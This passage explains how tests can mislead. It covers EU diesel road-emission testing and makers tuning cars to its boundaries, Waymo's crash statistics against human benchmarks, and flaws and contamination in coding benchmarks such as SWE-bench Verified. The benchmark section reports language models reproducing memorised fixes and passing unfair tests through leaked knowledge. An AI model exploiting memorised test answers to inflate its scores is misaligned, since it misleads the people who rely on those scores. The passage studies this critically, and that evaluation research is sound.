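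European officials had known for years that diesels emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The European Commission's own research centre reported the gap in 2011, and ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. After the scandal, authorities in eight European countries retested diesels from many makers. Almost all the recent models exceeded the NOx limit on the road, some by a factor of more than ten.

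### How the road test works

In September 2017, the EU made a road test compulsory for new models. In the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, technicians connect portable instruments to the exhaust and drive the car in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. The rules prescribe no route or speed trace. Instead, they set boundaries for a valid trip, which the Court of Auditors summarised in 2019:

| Condition | Boundaries |
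|---|---|
| Distance | At least 16 km each of urban, rural and motorway driving |
| Share of distance | Urban 29–44%, rural 23–43%, motorway 23–43% |
| Average speed | Urban 15–40 km/h, rural 60–90 km/h, motorway above 90 km/h |
| Stops | 6–30% of urban driving time |
| Temperature | 0 to 30 °C, or −7 to 35 °C in the extended range |
| Altitude | Up to 700 metres, or 1,300 metres in the extended range |
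| Total climb | At most 1,200 metres per 100 km |

An upper limit on speed multiplied by acceleration also excludes trips with aggressive driving, and a lower limit on acceleration excludes those with very gentle driving.

After the drive, the technicians check that the trip was valid, partly by comparing the car's carbon dioxide emissions with those from its laboratory test. They then calculate the average NOx per kilometre for the whole trip and for its urban part. They reduce the figures if part of the trip fell in the extended range, or if the car emitted far more carbon dioxide than in the laboratory. The car passes if both averages are below the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km multiplied by a conformity factor, which sets how far a car may exceed the limit on the road.

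DieselNet's technical guide *EU: Cars and Light Trucks: RDE Testing* traces how the factor fell from its initial 2.1, which allowed 168 mg/km. In January 2020, it dropped to 1.43 for new models, or about 114 mg/km. The Euro 6e rules, adopted in August 2022, lowered it to 1.10, or 88 mg/km. The factor is supposed to cover measurement error in the portable instruments, but the EU put that error at 50% when it set the first factor, so more than half of the original 110% margin above the limit was a concession to the makers.

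An RDE trip isn't a random sample of how people drive. Traffic and weather make its details hard to predict, but technicians choose the route and the day. The zero-failure bound therefore doesn't apply to a series of passed tests, and a passed test gives no estimate of how often the car exceeds the limit in use.

### Emissions before and after the change

Roadside remote sensing comes closer to a sample of real use. An instrument shines light through the exhaust of each passing car and measures how much of it the gases absorb. A camera reads the number plate so that researchers can look up the model and its emission standard. Each reading captures only an instant, but one campaign can cover tens of thousands of cars, and carmakers have no influence over which ones pass. The sampling frame is the traffic at the chosen sites, which are often slightly uphill so that engines are under load.

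Transport & Environment (2018), which campaigns for cleaner transport, published averages from over 700,000 European readings taken between 2011 and 2017. The data came from the TRUE Initiative, a partnership that includes ICCT and Transport & Environment. None of the cars had passed an RDE test.

| Diesel cars approved under | Laboratory limit for NOx (mg/km) | Roadside average (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
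| Euro 3 | 500 | 1,119 |
| Euro 4 | 250 | 992 |
| Euro 5 | 180 | 1,059 |
| Euro 6, before RDE | 80 | 453 |

From Euro 3 to Euro 5, the limit fell by 64%, while the roadside average fell by 5%. This is industry-wide overfitting to a test, since cars that met the stricter laboratory limit were barely cleaner on the road.

Cars approved after the change are much cleaner. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) plots roadside readings from 2013 to 2023 by model year and finds that the newest diesels emit nearly as little NOx as petrol cars. The road test probably caused much of the drop, because the laboratory limit stayed at 80 mg/km throughout Euro 6. According to the Court of Auditors, makers couldn't have met the road limits without better exhaust treatment. But other pressures grew at the same time, including a longer laboratory cycle, lawsuits and the threat of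 city bans on diesels. Comparing model years can't separate the effects of these pressures from the effect of the road test.

The newest diesels emit so little NOx that it is hard to measure with roadside instruments. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025) examined 359,502 readings from six campaigns in Poland, Italy, the Czech Republic and Switzerland between 2021 and 2023. They measured the instruments' noise using electric cars and petrol hybrids, which should emit practically no NOx, and set the detection limit at three standard deviations of that noise. The limit ranged from 1.05 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel in Milan to 3.78 in Krakow in winter, or roughly 45 to 160 mg/km for a car that burns five litres of diesel per 100 km. Many readings from diesels that had passed the road test fell below the limit.

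A single low reading in Krakow therefore can't show whether a car emits less than 80 mg/km. Averages over many cars are more informative because random noise largely cancels out. Yang and colleagues conclude that noise dominated the newest diesels' readings in two campaigns. In Krakow, the readings from the first generation of road-tested diesels had a spread of 1.23, against 0.89 for noise alone, which fits that conclusion. But in the Swiss campaign the spread was 1.02, against 0.31 for noise alone, so real differences between cars probably accounted for a good deal of it. The team also describes each group of cars by its most common reading, so readers learn little about the few cars with very high emissions.

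Stricter tests for new models don't reduce emissions from cars already on the road. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspected defeat devices are still in use in the EU and the UK, and that 11 million of them have emissions so high that they almost certainly contain a prohibited device. The estimate is based on emissions data, not inspections of each model's software, so it can't prove that any particular car has a defeat device.

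### Outside the boundaries

The RDE test's boundaries are public, as the NEDC's speed trace was. They allow far more variation than the trace did, so makers have to build cars that run cleanly on many different trips. But makers also know which trips the test excludes. The Court of Auditors warned in 2019 that makers might tune cars to the boundaries and that NOx emissions outside them could remain high.

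In 2018, Transport & Environment commissioned Emisia, a laboratory in Thessaloniki, to test this. Its drivers took three newly approved cars on two valid trips, one driven smoothly and one dynamically, and then twice on a route outside the test's boundaries, mainly those for altitude and climb. A diesel Honda Civic emitted 68 mg/km of NOx on the smooth trip and 162 on the dynamic one, just under the limit of 168. It emitted 1,450 mg/km on the first trip outside the boundaries and 2,025 on the second, partly because the car was burning soot out of its filter on the second trip.

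The two petrol cars emitted little NOx on any of the trips, but other pollutants rose on trips outside the test's boundaries. A Ford Fiesta's particle count went from close to the limit on valid trips to about two to three times the limit. An Opel Adam's carbon monoxide rose from at most 735 mg/km to more than 2,300 mg/km. The laboratory limit is 1,000 mg/km, but the road test only records carbon monoxide and sets no limit for it.

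These were preliminary results from one diesel, and the Civic wasn't typical. It relied on a NOx trap, which is cheaper and less effective than urea injection. When the German motor club ADAC tested diesels approved under the new rules, only the Civic emitted more than 80 mg/km on the road, DieselNet reports. The extra trips don't show whether Honda tuned the car to the test boundaries or fitted a trap that was inadequate for long climbs. But the effect is the same for a driver who lives in the mountains, and neither valid trip revealed it.

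Some ordinary driving falls outside the boundaries too. Transport & Environment compared the boundaries with 340 road tests from a joint programme with PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, which had designed its tests to match how average customers drive. Many of the rural and motorway sections came close to the limit for aggressive driving, and a significant share exceeded it. The programme's route west of Paris climbed about 1,000 metres per 100 km, close to the limit of 1,200, even though the area is fairly flat.

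The makers argued that critics were blaming new cars for the faults of old ones. In June 2018, their European association, ACEA, called the TRUE Initiative's roadside study misleading, according to Autovista24's *ACEA highlights the low real driving emissions of the latest diesel cars* (2018). ACEA had a point, because the study contained no cars approved under the road test. In November, ACEA published results for some 270 new diesel types, all well below the permitted NOx level on the road, according to Autocar Professional's *Modern diesels emit low pollutant emissions on road* (2018). These results are good evidence that the new diesels were cleaner in the conditions the test covers. They don't address Transport & Environment's objection, because they came from official approval tests, which have to stay within the test's boundaries.

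A passed test supports only the claim that one car of this type, on one trip within the boundaries, emitted no more than the permitted average of NOx, both overall and in town. It doesn't cover colder weather, higher mountains, harder acceleration or the effects of age. Choosing at random among all valid trips wouldn't close these gaps. A maker couldn't prepare for any particular trip, but it would still know the sampling frame and could save money on emissions control outside it. To remove that incentive, officials would have to run some tests beyond the published boundaries, even if they applied a looser limit there.

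### Checks on customers' cars

Approval tests use new vehicles supplied by the maker. Since 2019, the authorities that approve a model have also had to run road tests on customers' cars, which may be up to five years old or have been driven up to 100,000 kilometres. EU law also lets recognised third parties, such as environmental groups, run their own tests, and makers have to give them the necessary data. An outside tester can choose a car the maker has had no chance to prepare, and the maker can't predict who will test which model. Independent groups also have no approval fees to lose. They can also drive outside the legal test's boundaries, as Transport & Environment did, though a high result there doesn't mean the car has failed it.

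Cost limits how many cars they can test. The portable instruments alone cost around €80,000, according to the Court of Auditors. The Court suggests using cheaper sensors or roadside readings to pick out suspicious models for a full test. Official checks are small too. The Court expected authorities in countries such as France and Spain to check about five models a year each, with three to ten cars per model. In Belgium, an inspection for Mobilité Wallonie (2025) covered three cars from each of two Honda model families and took seven months.

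Three cars may be enough to expose a design fault, which every car of that model shares, but they are far too few to find faults that affect only some cars. If testers draw three cars at random and all pass, the exact zero-failure bound still allows up to 63% of the model's cars to fail (the 3/n approximation is inaccurate for such small samples). With ten cars, the figure is 26%.

Yet a small number of faulty cars can cause much of the pollution. In a survey of more than 1,300 diesel taxis in eight cities, Transport & Environment found abnormally high soot emissions from about 4%, probably because their filters were broken or had been removed. It estimated that this share of cars would raise the whole fleet's particle emissions by 75%. A random sample of three cars would include at least one of these only about 12% of the time, and the official checks don't cover tampering. The European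 Commission has proposed roadside screening of at least 30% of registered vehicles, which would find many more of these cars. But Yang and colleagues warn that as normal readings fall to the level of the instruments' noise, it becomes harder to set a reliable threshold for identifying the worst cars.

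## Self-driving cars: counting crashes over real miles

Official exhaust checks cover a few cars of each model, but a company that runs driverless taxis can record every crash on every mile its fleet drives. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the largest such record in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. They had far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on similar streets. It is less certain whether they also have fewer fatal crashes, because only a handful happen even over this distance.

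### How many miles a proof takes

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel to prove that it was safe. Road crashes in the United States had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths, which at the human rate means about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distances are about 70 times shorter:

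| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the shortest distance required to assess death rates, and about 500 years to cover the longest. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving before release, and recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing.

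Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven farther than every distance in the injuries column. But it drove most of those miles as a taxi service, after it had judged the cars safe enough for the public.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on three main outcomes, whoever caused the crash. The last two columns of this table multiply out its published rates and percentages:

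| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Expected from human drivers over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 440 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 58 | 3 |

With 180 injury crashes, the 95% margin of error on Waymo's rate is about 15%, tighter than the 20% that Kalra and Paddock aimed for. Three serious crashes are too few for a precise rate, but they are far fewer than the benchmark's 58. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, Waymo's cars have at least 85% fewer serious crashes. The count could still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report.

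The human benchmarks need more scrutiny than the margins of error. They come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's own figures are per vehicle, so comparing them with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

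Waymo then adjusts for location, because a taxi service spends more time in busy districts than the average driver does. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in a city's suburbs and five in its centre, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. Their average is 1.8. A taxi fleet that drives half its miles in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 3.0, the rate human drivers would have if they divided their miles the same way. Waymo does this calculation with small map squares, weighting the human crash rate in each square by the miles its own cars drive there.

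A further adjustment covers crashes that never reach the police. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the figure by nearly half. Without that correction, the injury benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. Those two benchmarks are probably too low, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

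Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Its cars also drive many miles with nobody inside who could be injured. That can't explain most of the gap, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

### Why deaths remain uncertain

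Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, but an outsider can make a rough comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected over 271.3 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 vehicles with human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which suggests about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. This benchmark suits Waymo better because it leaves out freeways and counts vehicles the same way Waymo does.

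Public records show at least two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars within the company's count. On 19 January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo in 2025*. On 14 September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. The impact threw him into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports that this Waymo was also empty and that the other driver fled. A third death falls outside the count because it happened in Dallas in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

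Waymo's cars had two fatal crashes where human drivers would have had about six. That is encouraging, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer by luck about 6% of the time. If the expected number is three instead of six, the chance is 43%. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is anywhere from a 96% reduction to a 20% increase compared with the IIHS figures.

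Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. With two deaths, the same claim takes about 578 million miles, so 271 million is less than half the distance needed. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it could reach 578 million in about a year and a half if nobody else died, but reaching 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years.

The fall in serious injuries doesn't establish a similar fall in deaths, because the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ between Waymo's cars and human drivers. For human drivers in these cities, roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or death is fatal. Waymo's city figures imply that one of its three such crashes happened in the Phoenix area and two around San Francisco, so the two known deaths probably account for most of them. Three crashes are too few to establish a different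 ratio, but they don't support the assumption that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

### Which roads and cities the miles cover

Waymo's customers choose where it drives most of its miles, so its crash record reflects how the service is used much more closely than a record from a tester's planned route would. Real driving also exposes failures that a simulation of the software could miss. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 earlier crashes and found that the crash most clearly attributable to Waymo happened when a front wheel came off.

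The sampling frame is the trips Waymo offered in five areas, none of which gets much snow. The cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes. Waymo had driven only limited distances on freeways, which its benchmarks exclude. On 17 November 2026, California ordered the company off the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company's good record on city streets was not evidence that its cars could handle construction zones on freeways.

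An earlier freeway crash shows how the counting rules can leave out harm that a Waymo helped to cause. According to Understanding AI, a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car wasn't cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it includes only those in which something touches the Waymo. The company has a fair reason for the rule, since police records don't list untouched vehicles either, so the human benchmark omits similar cases. But if driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the comparison will miss part of the difference.

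Results by city give some idea of what would carry over to a new one:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

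Waymo's injury crash rate varies by a factor of less than two between cities, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three. The percentage reduction therefore depends mostly on Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in each city. For another warm city with similar streets, a forecast of 0.5 to 0.9 injury crashes per million miles would be more reliable than a forecast of an 82% reduction from the human benchmark.

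Atlanta is a small test of this reasoning, since Waymo (2026) added it to the analysis only in June. Waymo's cars had about 7 injury crashes there, compared with roughly 56 expected from human drivers, and their crash rate was within the range of the cities already in the analysis. Other drivers' habits could still raise the rate elsewhere. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

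Practically none of the 271.3 million miles were driven on snowy roads, so this record puts no useful upper limit on the crash rate in a Denver winter. Waymo cars were already on the road in Denver by August, when a driver rear-ended one that was yielding to a pedestrian (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

### Pooling miles across software versions

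Waymo keeps changing its software and hardware but combines the miles from all versions. If every change restarted the count, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would require, the current version might have only a few weeks of evidence behind it. Waymo replies that splitting the data would make each comparison less certain, and that recent miles already make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. It adds that researchers routinely pool data from different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling helps measure how a technology has affected safety overall, but someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo tomorrow needs to know about the version it will be running.

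For injuries, a version doesn't need many miles of its own. In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week. Human drivers would have had about 15 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's average rate implies two or three. A version installed on every car could therefore show within about a week that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. (A cautious company would install it on a few cars first, so it would take longer.)

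A version that is worse than its predecessor is much harder to spot. If an update doubled the injury rate, the fleet would have about five injury crashes in a week instead of two or three, but a week with five sometimes happens by chance at the old rate too. The pooled total of 180 would hardly change. A week's driving at the human rate would produce fewer than 0.1 fatal crashes, so a version would have to stay in use for years to build up a meaningful fatal-crash record of its own.

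Subtracting an older set of results from the latest gives a rough check on recent versions. Through the end of 2025, Waymo had counted 170.7 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The remaining 100 million miles, nearly all from the first half of 2026, had about 64 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 360, which is again about 82% fewer. The later versions were about as good on average as the earlier ones, though this check could miss a bad version that ran for only a week or two.

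Pooling also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Waymo calculates them as if crashes happened independently, but every car on the same version has the same faults. A fault that appears in all of them at once can cause many crashes in an hour, even after years of good results. In April 2026, an outage stopped robotaxis from Apollo Go, a Chinese service, all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had reported more than 118 million driverless miles.

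### The Insurance Institute's study

In a July 2026 study, Teoh and colleagues accounted for under-reporting by removing the Waymo crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers conceal. This was necessary because federal rules at the time made companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

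The three researchers began with 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024, covering all companies that tested highly automated cars. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under manual control, those that involved no real crash, and two that lacked a usable description, which left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They classed 159 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver.

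| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall reduction of 68% has a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. The apparent increase in Austin comes from two crashes, about what human drivers would have had over the same distance. So few crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere between 0.4 and 13 per million miles, a range too wide to support a conclusion about Austin. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

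The size of Waymo's lead over human drivers in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars, which drove mostly in the city, with human drivers across a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Their human injury rate is 1.27 per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from location and from doubtful mileage data (the official San Francisco figures jumped in 2024). Measured against 1.9, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower instead of 90%. Waymo's rate is well below the human rate with either benchmark, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the published percentage suggests.

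The study's main weakness, as its authors say, is that it relies on judgement calls about descriptions that often lack detail. They counted every "maybe" against the self-driving cars. They also compared their verdicts with signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable and 16% of those they had not. The study also isn't fully independent of Waymo. The company supplied the mileage and its own crash reports, and two of the three authors had previously worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

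Beating the average human driver is also a modest standard, since that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo responds that the comparison measures the cars' effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a tougher comparison from a study of insurance claims it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of the newest cars.

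Other critics object to counting crashes at all. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) quotes Ahmed Banafa, who points out that crash data miss unsafe behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a similar complaint from safety advocates that Waymo's own figures don't count a Waymo that blocks an ambulance. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly broke the rules around school buses in Austin, and incidents continued afterwards.

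Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, says people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles, not by one viral video, Smart Cities Dive reports. That is a good answer to someone who generalises from a single crash, but it doesn't address Banafa's objection. A fleet could illegally pass stopped school buses a hundred times without a crash, and the next time it might kill a child. Violations and near misses can warn of such rare disasters before any appear in the crash rate.

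Nobody can repeat the study for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish enough mileage data. Cruise, a former rival, had 41 of the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues classed as reportable or possibly reportable, but they couldn't calculate a rate without its mileage. In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to make every company report its miles by month and location. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, considers Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But he says the present data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

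### Release rests on a safety case

Waymo uses the crash record as a check after deployment, not to decide whether a new version is safe enough. Before release, it tests each candidate against acceptance criteria and relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The wider evidence includes simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

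This division of labour partly solves the problem of pooling. Miles driven by older versions are little direct evidence about a version that has never been on the road, but they are some evidence about the process that approved the older ones. Waymo argues that good results build confidence in its release process, including for new areas. The argument is reasonable for injuries on city streets, where cars approved by the same process have had low injury rates in five places over several years. It is weaker for situations that the process may have overlooked from the start. The problems with school buses and freeway construction zones came to light when Waymo's cars were already carrying the public.

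## Coding and forecasting benchmarks refilled with new questions

Programming benchmarks have mostly tested every new language model on the same problems. SWE-bench Verified, the best known of these fixed benchmarks, became the standard measure of programming ability in 2024 but lost most of its usefulness within two years. Some newer benchmarks keep adding problems published after the models' training data ends, and one uses questions about events that haven't happened yet.

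### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench consists of real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone reports a fault as an issue, and a programmer proposes a repair, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the official code. The benchmark gives a model the issue and the code from before the repair, but hides the tests used to grade it. The model passes if its change makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair, which make up SWE-bench Verified.

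The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

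Most of the flaws were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the problem description. For example, one pull request fixed three faults in a mathematics library. The problem description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

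The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI also looked for leaked problems. It used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for memorized content, over 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the task. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

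Leaks can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't clearly specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An equally good programmer who didn't know the project's later history would probably have failed.

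OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, another fixed suite. Less than five months later, in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports.

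Scores on the old suite kept rising. Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% as of September. That leaves 15 of the 500 problems unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found flawed. It may have inferred what the tests would require from each project's conventions, or remembered the fixes, and the score would be the same either way.

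### How organisers refill a benchmark

Programming contests are the simplest source of new problems because their organisers have already written the tests. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues launched in 2024, takes problems from three contest sites and labels each with its publication date. Testers can then score a model on only the problems published after its training data end.

Real repairs need much more preparation. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe how the cloud company Nebius automated the work:

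| Step | What the software does | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Downloads pull requests linked to GitHub issues | About 450,000 pull requests from over 30,000 projects |
| Filter | Keeps merged repairs that changed 1 to 15 files and included tests | About 153,400 candidates |
| Install | Has a language model work out how to install each project | A working installation for at least one task in 31% of projects |
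| Check | Runs the tests with and without the human repair, and keeps the task if at least one fails without it and all pass with it | 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects |
| Select | Chooses tasks for the benchmark | 294 tasks from 169 projects |

Nebius then runs every model through the same simple program, five times per task, and averages the results. The leaderboard marks a score in red if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. The rule is cautious because training data usually end months before release. As new tasks arrive, the leaderboard moves to a more recent period and drops the old tasks from the ranking. By June 2026, the collection had grown to 860 tasks in monthly batches (Andriushchenko 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*).

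LiveBench has questions in six categories, including programming, mathematics and data analysis. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions with objectively correct answers, so that no person or language model has to judge the responses. The organisers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, which would renew the whole set every six months. At that pace, a model whose training data ended three months ago could have seen about half of the questions. To reduce this risk, the organisers delay publishing the newest questions (UK AI Security Institute, *LiveBench*).

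Automation has reduced the workload that Al-Lawati and colleagues warned about, at least for some kinds of question. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to collect recent images and write 5,900 new questions about them. An update costs about $30 and takes one to two hours. When people checked the answers, 96% were correct.

Automated checks are less reliable for software repairs. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to predict how human reviewers would rate each task. It agreed with the reviewers 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It agreed 79% of the time on whether the issue was clear, which was no better than always giving the more common answer. The model can therefore easily let through the faults that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. For some tasks in the February 2026 round,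 SWE-rebench (2026) began giving models the names of the functions that the tests call, which addresses cases like `get_annotation`.

### How a harder month can look like lost ability

A fixed suite is equally difficult every time, but new questions can be harder or easier than the old ones. Researchers call this difficulty drift. Suppose January's round contains 70 easy problems and 30 hard ones, and February's contains 40 easy and 60 hard. Model A solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, so it scores 75% in January. Its successor, model B, is released in February and solves 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, but it scores only 68% because that round has more hard problems.

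| | January round | February round |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 60% |
| Model B | Not tested | 68% |

If the organisers test each model only on problems from the month of its release, they publish scores of 75% for A and 68% for B. Programming ability then seems to have fallen by 7 points, even though B is better at both kinds of problem. Testing A on February's problems as well corrects this, because both models then face the same problems and B leads by 8 points.

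A did not change between rounds, so its 15-point drop also shows that February's round was about 15 points harder. B would therefore have scored roughly 83% in January. The true figure is 81.5%, because the additional hard problems lowered B's score slightly less than A's. If A is no longer available, any other model that ran in both rounds can take its place.

When models of different ages are compared on the same problems, newer problems are safer because they can't have been in the older model's training data. The newer model may have trained on the older problems, so testing it on January's round could bring back the leaks that refilling was meant to remove.

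SWE-rebench had a large jump in the opposite direction at the start of 2026. The January figures come from the news site AI-Radar and the February ones from SWE-rebench:

| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
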